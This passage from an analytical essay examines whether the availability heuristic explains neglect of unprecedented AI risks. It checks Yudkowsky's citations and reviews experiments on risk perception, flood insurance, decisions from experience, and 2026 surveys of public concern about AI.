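| Errors about causes of death correlated at .85 and .89 with newspaper reporting | Correct after an adjustment for the true death counts |
| A message about risk or benefit changed the other rating "in each case" | Correct except for the low-benefit message, which did this only for natural gas |
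| Time pressure greatly increased the inverse relation | Correct for the correlations within items, but the correlation between items hardly changed |

Years later, a LessWrong user called MoreOn checked the statement about accidents and disease by looking up the pairs in the 1978 article, and posted the results in a comment on Yudkowsky's blog post on availability. Disease was correctly chosen as the deadlier by 57 percent of the students and 79 percent of the League of Women Voters members. The students' average estimate of the ratio of disease deaths to accident deaths was 1.62 and the League members' was 11.6, while the true ratio was 15.4. (MoreOn describes these as ratios in favour of accidents, but the percentages make sense only if they favour disease.) So the students did think the two were nearly equal, but the League members came fairly close to the true ratio.

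The newspaper correlations are harder to interpret. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, a draft of a review that Yudkowsky cites, report that people's estimates correlated at about .70 with the number of deaths in the newspapers. The figures of .89 and .85 are partial correlations, which remove the influence of the true death counts from both measures:

partial correlation = (r(estimate, news) − r(estimate, truth) × r(news, truth)) / √((1 − r(estimate, truth)²) × (1 − r(news, truth)²))

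Suppose that estimates correlate at .89 with the true counts, as they did in the 1978 motor vehicle group, and that newspaper reports correlate with them at .36. The partial correlation is then

(.70 − .89 × .36) / √(.208 × .870) = .89

Yudkowsky's description of this as a correlation between errors and selective reporting is fair if "error" means a departure from the trend rather than from the true count. But the number is less impressive than it sounds, because the true counts in this example account for 79 percent of the variation in estimates. Newspaper reports account for 79 percent of the remaining 21 percent, or about a sixth of the total.

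He also leaves out Slovic and colleagues' warning about concluding that newspaper coverage biases people's perceptions. They wrote that people's opinions about what is important might also influence the newspapers.

The chapter's quotation about floods comes from a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates. It joins a remark on page 92, about people's inability to imagine floods that have never occurred, to two sentences from page 140, though the chapter presents it as one passage with some words left out. Kates wrote both parts, and combining them doesn't distort his view. Naked Capitalism's *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* (2007) credits the same words to Kunreuther and colleagues (1993), as does Yudkowsky's own 2007 blog post. The mistake may have come from a version of the chapter earlier than the August 2006 draft, which already names Kates.

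### What the chapter left out

Yudkowsky expected some readers to doubt the experiments. He told them that researchers had already tried the obvious variations and found the results "to be robust", but that he had no space to go into the details.

Critics had already published reasons to doubt some of the experiments he cited on availability. In 1997, Benjamin and Dougan, and separately Hakes and Viscusi, reinterpreted the estimates of deaths. In 1998, Sedlmeier and colleagues challenged the letter study and described earlier work in which English speakers correctly judged R to be more common in third place than in first. In 2005, Hertwig and colleagues compared availability with other explanations of how people judge causes of death. The chapter's reference list includes none of these papers.

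Some of the omissions count against him more than others. The 1998 study undermines his opening example, but he could have replaced it with the experiment on famous names. The 1997 papers suggest that people's errors about death counts needn't be irrational, but people still make them. The 2005 study supports availability by recall and counts mainly against the emphasis on newspapers. Pachur's much stronger evidence against a link to newspaper coverage came 16 years after the book.

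In fairness, Yudkowsky was writing an introduction, and he says that he wants to intrigue readers into learning more. He also acknowledges that no experimental literature yet existed on the psychology of existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or future potential). He was therefore applying every finding in the chapter to a subject on which nobody had tested it.

*Facts vs. Fears* makes two further points that would have helped readers judge the application to AI. One is that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. In the example given, scientists in the 1970s publicly raised the possibility that new organisms from recombinant DNA research might escape from laboratories. Some soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Like AI risk, this was an unprecedented risk from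 a new technology, and Slovic and colleagues used availability to explain why people worried about it too much.

The other is an experiment that bears more directly on neglect than the findings about letters or newspapers. Students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was responsible. Those who saw the full diagram assigned 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the six main branches missing, and should have assigned about 47 percent to that category if they had noticed what was missing. They assigned only twice as much as the first group. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. People can evidently overlook causes they aren't shown, even ones they know well. That gives some support to Yudkowsky's general idea, though car failures are familiar and his idea concerns unprecedented events.

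### Stronger versions and other writers

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *Availability*, a September 2007 blog post reproduced on the website Read the Sequences. He writes that availability seems to cause an "absurdity bias", in which people don't recall events that have never happened and so deem them "to have probability zero". In the chapter, published the following year, he writes only that people may tend to underestimate such risks. Someone can underestimate a risk without ruling it out, for example by thinking an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance when the real chance is 5 percent.

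A second post from 2007, *The Affect Heuristic*, repeated much of the chapter's page on affect. It added an experiment in which people thought a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people was more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 percent, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

Popular accounts simplified the findings further. The finance blog Naked Capitalism wrote in August 2007 that people say "almost without exception" that homicide is more frequent than suicide. The two groups' average estimates in 1978 were only 13 and 26 percent higher for homicide than for suicide, which doesn't suggest such near-unanimity. *Facts vs. Fears* does report that some people in one experiment were very confident of the wrong answer, giving odds of more than 50 to 1, but they made up only 30 percent of the group.

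Students at the University of California, San Diego, later repeated the comparison of newspaper coverage with causes of death, using newer data. In their post, *Charting deaths reality vs reported*, they say readers might know the original study from Yudkowsky's blog post. They describe the study as a comparison of deaths with newspaper reports and don't mention people's estimates. That comparison is the half of the finding that has held up well, but it doesn't measure what people believe.

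Legal scholars made related arguments at about the same time. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner asked why governments were doing so little about catastrophic risks. He considered psychological, cultural and economic obstacles, including politicians' short terms, which give them little to gain from preventing a disaster that would probably happen after they left office. Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), used availability to explain both too much fear and too little. Americans reacted strongly to terrorism after the September 11 attacks, but much less to climate change, for which they had no comparable event to remember. Sunstein's use of availability is closer to the original research than Yudkowsky's, because he compares a risk that has a vivid example with one that doesn't, and expects errors in both directions.

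Later writers put more emphasis on the lack of past examples. Jonathan Wiener, in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), argued that societies mismanage rare catastrophes partly because of an "unavailability heuristic". His other reasons were numbness to mass death and the weakness of legal penalties, which can't deter anyone from causing a disaster that would also destroy the courts. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote that availability is a decent guide to many risks, because people can learn to manage them by trial and error, but fails completely for existential catastrophes, because nobody can experience one until it is too late.

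Ord and Wiener are right that humanity can't learn from repeated extinctions, which follows from logic alone. The claim that people therefore think extinction unlikely is psychological. By 2020 writers were stating it more confidently than Yudkowsky had in 2008, although the research on availability had become less favourable to it in the meantime.

### Yudkowsky's warning about accusing others of bias

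Yudkowsky saw that people could easily misuse this kind of argument. He describes experiments by Taber and Lodge on political opinions, in which people who knew more about politics were better at finding fault with arguments they disliked. Learning about biases can have the same effect, because it gives people new reasons to dismiss an opponent. He therefore avoids telling people about overconfidence until he has explained confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

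Yudkowsky cautions at the end of the chapter that anyone who suspects a psychological error should first show that the other person has the facts wrong. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" he asks. Estimating the probability of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record, and calling someone's asteroid story apocalyptic doesn't change that probability. He reasons the same way about AI. The writer Joel Garreau seemed to consider a slow rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a very fast one, and Yudkowsky replies that the speed is a technical question that psychologising can't answer.

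He thought that the research on biases was at least harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. If you accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, you naturally go on to list the details that make their story improbable, and they can dispute each one. But if you accuse someone of availability bias, saying that they dismiss AI risk because they can't remember an AI catastrophe, you give them nothing to check. They can just as easily reply that you believe in it because you have seen too many films.

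## Whether availability explains neglect of unprecedented AI risks

Researchers can test the claim that availability biases people's judgments of AI risk by measuring what people can recall or imagine before asking them how likely an AI catastrophe is. Without that measurement, the availability heuristic can explain calm about AI as well as it explains alarm.

### The direction of the error

The 1978 study is a poor basis for predicting neglect. Its participants overestimated most of the rare causes of death, and even estimated some deaths from smallpox, which killed nobody. If the primary bias applied directly to AI, people would overestimate the risk if it is small and underestimate it if it is large. The prediction therefore depends on the probability that people are arguing about.

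In 1980, Slovic and colleagues used availability to explain both neglect and alarm. They wrote that people neglect flood risks because they rely on experience, and that sales of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and then fall as memories fade. They attributed alarm over recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, to public discussion of its possible dangers.

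They relied on a 1978 account by Rosenberg to describe the alarm. At first, people praised the scientists who had warned of the dangers for their social responsibility. Then the debate became heated, and many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Critics eventually vilified the same scientists.

Nobody could remember a disaster caused by recombinant DNA, so on this account people relied on imagined scenarios instead of memories. That is possible, but the only evidence is one commentator's description of a public debate, and nobody measured how easily people could imagine an escaped organism. Five years later, in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) used recombinant DNA as an example of technologies that had "yet to catch the public's eye". They predicted that it could meet the same opposition as nuclear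 power if the public noticed it. Perhaps the alarm of the 1970s had faded by then, or had never spread far beyond scientists, officials and journalists.

Some experimental evidence suggests that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) cites a study in which people who were asked to imagine events such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested raised their estimates of how likely those events were.

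To test this for AI, a researcher could give people two minutes to describe ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and ask how vividly they picture each one. A few weeks later, the same people would estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. If people judge this risk by availability, those who produced more scenarios, or produced them more easily, should give higher estimates.

Worried people may collect scenarios because they are worried, so the researcher would also need to randomly assign some participants to imagine an AI catastrophe and others to imagine something unrelated. If the two groups gave the same estimates of the risk, availability would be a poor explanation of both neglect and alarm. If the first group gave higher estimates, imagery would matter, but we still wouldn't know whether people's usual estimates are too low.

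### Learning about rare events from experience

Experiments on choices based on experience fit the claim about neglect better than studies of how people estimate deaths do, because people in these experiments act as if they give rare events too little weight.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa three gambling problems each, from a set of six. Half read a description of the two options that listed every outcome and its probability. The other half saw two buttons and could press them as often as they liked. Each press showed a random outcome from one option. When they had seen enough, they chose one option to play for real money.

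In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned about the options by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

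Much of this difference comes from small samples. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, and so saw only about seven outcomes from each option. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a probability of 1 percent and each person gets 20 draws, about 82 percent of people (0.99²⁰) never see it. Another 17 percent see it once, and if they judge by their own sample, they will think its probability is 5 percent, which is five times too high. The remaining 2 percent or so see it at least twice. Averaged over everyone, the observed frequency is still 1 percent, but most people have no sign that the event can happen. A person needs 69 draws to have an even chance of seeing it.

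Similarly, in another problem tested in Haifa, one option had a 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, and 18 of the 25 students who sampled it never saw the win.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 such choices. The gap between description and experience averaged 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in Haifa. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. When people decided how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome 36 percent of the time. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap but not the only one, since a gap remained even when people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequencies.

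These results help explain why people neglect rare hazards that do happen. If 100 people each take 20 draws, some of them will almost certainly see the 1 percent event and can tell the others. Human extinction would leave no survivors, so nobody can have it in their sample or tell others about it.

A record with no catastrophes can also be weak evidence of safety. Twenty years without a catastrophe are certain if it is impossible, but still 82 percent likely if it has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The Bayes factor in favour of "impossible" is therefore only 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2. For AI, the evidence is even weaker because the systems of 20 years ago were very different from today's.

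Hertwig and Wulff discuss the nearly 800,000 people who live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. As a simple model of what residents learn from living there, they use Laplace's rule of succession. After n safe days, the rule gives

chance that the next day is safe = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 years, or 7,305 days, this is above 0.999. But the rule can also be extended to the next m days:

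chance that all of the next m days are safe = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Over another 20 years, the probability of an eruption is almost exactly one half. The rule is crude because it starts by treating every possible daily probability of an eruption as equally likely. Still, it shows how someone who is right to feel safe about tomorrow could wrongly feel just as safe about the next two decades. People who use AI every day without disaster could make the same mistake.

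However, people also read warnings about AI, and in the gambling experiments those who read descriptions acted as if they gave rare events too much weight. Hertwig and Wulff point out that people can learn from descriptions about things that nobody will ever experience. They also report that experience often has more influence than description when the two conflict. One could therefore predict that people who mostly read about AI will worry about it too much, and that people who mostly use it will worry too little.

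Neither prediction is secure. The descriptions in the experiments gave exact, undisputed probabilities, but no such figure exists for an AI catastrophe. Hertwig and Wulff write that research on this gap is "mute" about cases where people have neither experience nor a description of the probabilities. The stakes were also tiny, with 32 points worth 64 cents in Haifa. Extinction would be both rare and extreme, and according to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023), researchers have generally studied rare outcomes and extreme outcomes separately.

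### Flood insurance

Decisions about flood insurance involve much higher stakes. Yudkowsky cited people's reluctance to buy it, even at subsidised prices, as evidence about availability, but the research that Slovic and colleagues reviewed in 1985 suggests several other reasons for this reluctance.

Surveys found that many homeowners didn't know what insurance they could buy, what it covered or how likely a flood was. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against likely small losses and tended to refuse insurance against unlikely large ones. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and would be unable to live normally if they worried about every unlikely threat. People also seemed to regard insurance as an investment, and insurance against common losses pays out more often. Most homeowners expected no government aid after a disaster.

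None of these reasons requires a failure of memory, and one remedy didn't require a vivid memory either. Someone who considers a single year may ignore a flood with a 1 percent annual probability. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such flood is

1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22

Slovic and colleagues report that considering a longer period made disasters seem more probable to people in the laboratory.

Memory or news does seem to affect whether people buy insurance after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied flood insurance policies across the United States over 18 years. After a large flood, the number of policies per person in flooded communities rose by up to 9 percent, then declined until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with flooded ones, the rise was about a third as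 large. Most American communities have decades of flood records, so residents should learn little about the risk from one more flood.

Availability predicts this rise and decline. So does a model in which people learn sensibly from the floods they know about, if they gradually forget old floods or if new residents arrive who never knew about them. Gallagher found that insurance returned to its earlier level faster in growing communities, which is some evidence that new residents contribute to the decline.

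The decline may also have had an administrative cause. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, studied New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Inside the official flood zone, insurance take-up rose sharply and fell back after three years. They attribute this to a rule requiring recipients of disaster aid to keep flood insurance for that long. Just outside the zone, take-up stayed high for about a decade, which suggests that people who had been flooded changed their minds about the risk and didn't forget it. But the aid rule doesn't easily explain Gallagher's results for communities that saw the flood only on television.

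The flood studies are good evidence that people take more precautions after a hazard strikes, but they don't show that people take none beforehand. Before Sandy, homeowners up to 250 metres outside New York's flood zone had about 26 policies for every 100 houses, compared with 78 inside the zone. Those outside weren't required to buy insurance, and many may never have been flooded. They did know that floods happen, whereas someone judging an unprecedented risk has no past cases to go on. Insurance also benefits the person who buys it, but nobody can buy private protection against extinction.

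### Worry, priority and action

One should check whether people neglect AI risk before explaining why. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 24–28 September 2026. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

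In an Associated Press article on the survey, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) write that the risk of AI escaping human control and hurting people has become a more pressing concern. They add that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems are calling for a slowdown.

It is hard to call this public indifferent to AI. But people can worry about AI without worrying about extinction, and Labow reports no question about extinction. People who think AI is developing too quickly may be thinking of their jobs, and "human control" can mean many things.

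People can also tell an interviewer that something is very important without giving anything up. About as many said so about protecting workers, and most said so about the environment and the economy. A survey would have to make people choose, for example between slower AI development and cheaper medical care, to find out what they want the government to put first.

Evidence about action is more limited. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation. Most of them work for advocacy groups, so they know the campaigns well but have an interest in how campaigners spend their effort. If they are right, many people worry about AI without doing much about it. Availability doesn't explain that combination very well, because it is supposed to reduce action by making the risk seem unlikely.

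The best evidence on extinction itself comes from three 2024 experiments with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated statements about what AI might do.

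In the third experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, and that a catastrophe was less likely within ten years. These ratings fit the availability heuristic, since everyone can think of examples of misinformation, but they also fit a sensible judgment that harms already happening are more likely than one that has never happened.

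Participants gave an existential catastrophe about the same impact rating as the immediate harms, even though the question asked how significant each would be *if it occurred*. Availability is a theory about how people judge frequency and probability, so it doesn't explain this. People may respond weakly to the number of victims, as Yudkowsky argued. Or they may have rated every serious harm highly, which would leave little room on a 10-point scale for something worse.

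Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rise on a 10-point scale was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Reading about catastrophic risks did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

Availability predicts this result, but the headlines gave people relevant information as well as images, including the information that scientists are worried. The researchers also realised after the first experiment that their question about capability mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. They measured support for a petition and for AI regulation in the earlier experiments too, but the main article doesn't report whether the headlines affected either.

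### One feeling about AI

The affect heuristic predicts that people who see large benefits in AI will tend to see small risks in it. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment could test this, because the same people rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, and one group had read only good news. The article gives average ratings but no correlations between risk and benefit ratings, so it doesn't show whether the inverse relation holds for AI. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the correlations. Even a strong inverse relation could come from trust in AI companies rather than from feelings about AI, as it could for nuclear power.

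One of their results is slight evidence against the idea that people judge AI from a single feeling. A factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together, separated existential risks from immediate ones. If people relied only on an overall like or dislike of AI, answers about both kinds of risk should have formed one group. But the two groups could still be correlated, so feelings may explain part of the pattern.

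### Whether vivid events raise concern

If availability keeps concern low, a vivid event should raise it, at least for a while. In September 2026, staff resigned from leading AI companies with public warnings about the technology. AP-NORC conducted its interviews late that month, but a single survey can't show whether concern had risen. Researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after the resignations, and ideally again some months later.

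The later survey would matter because concern might return to its earlier level, as with flood insurance. If concern fell back even though nobody had answered the warnings, fading memory would be a plausible explanation. If it stayed high, people would seem to have changed their minds, like the homeowners just outside New York's flood zone. A rise in concern after a resignation would prove little by itself, because the resignation is evidence as well as a memorable story. An employee who gives up a good job to warn the public may know something outsiders don't.

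### Other reasons for doing little

People might do little about AI risk for several reasons unrelated to memory. The table compares what people would believe if each explanation were true, and what would then change their minds or behaviour.

| Explanation | What people believe | What should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A catastrophe is unlikely, because they can't easily recall or imagine one | Imagining a catastrophe, even without new evidence |
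| Disagreement about the probability | A catastrophe is unlikely, although they may know the scenarios well | Evidence about the disputed steps in the argument |
| Distrust of the messengers | The people giving the warnings are mistaken or have other motives | The same warning from someone they trust |
| Shared costs and distant benefits | The risk may be serious, but a sacrifice by one person or country would achieve little | An agreement that makes others contribute too |
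| Nothing to do | The risk may be serious, but they know of no useful action | A specific step that could plausibly help |

Some sceptics know the scenarios in enough detail to imagine an AI catastrophe, so disagreement about the probability must explain at least some of the lack of concern. For example, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critiques two works from 2025 that predict disaster, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In El Louadi's summary, both rely on three steps: AI rapidly improves itself, it becomes far more capable than people, and its goals turn out to be lethal to us.

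A chain like this can turn moderate disagreements into a very large one. Suppose one person gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and another gives each step 20 percent. Their estimates for the whole chain are

0.8³ = 0.51 and 0.2³ = 0.008

The first person thinks disaster is 64 times as likely as the second person does. Both could have read the same books and remembered them equally well.

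Some critics also distrust the people who give the warnings. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) describes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. It also discusses a *Nature* editorial that criticised "fearmongering narratives". Hoes and Gilardi mention another complaint, that talk of extinction serves technology companies by drawing attention away from harms they are already causing.

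Distrust is easier to test than most of these explanations. A researcher could give everyone the same description of an AI catastrophe but tell some that it came from a company director, others a university scientist and others a government agency. If people judge only by what they can imagine, the source shouldn't matter. A lack of vivid examples therefore wouldn't explain why people took the description less seriously when told it came from the company director.

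Even people who believe the warnings may not act if the effort is theirs but the benefit is shared. Suppose a campaign would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if a million people each gave it ten hours. An average participant would reduce the risk by one part in 100 million. That reduction would benefit everyone, including people not yet born, but the ten hours would come entirely from the participant. Governments have a similar problem. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed slowing AI because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. A vivid picture of disaster wouldn't remove that concern, but an agreement that China also kept might.

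The AP-NORC results fit this explanation reasonably well, since people who can't do much about AI themselves might want the government to act. But many of them may not expect it to act well. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

People may also do nothing about AI risks because nobody has given them anything useful to do. Slovic and colleagues calculated that a single car trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing someone, but that 40,000 trips over a lifetime raised it to about 1 percent. People who considered the lifetime risk favoured seat belts more than people who considered one trip. They could act on this by wearing a seat belt on their next trip, but someone equally worried about AI has no obvious equivalent.

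Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people also neglect these risks because they avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Availability predicts this result too, because many people know someone who has lost a job. To separate familiarity from personal relevance, a researcher could compare a familiar harm that is unlikely to affect the reader with an unfamiliar one that probably will.
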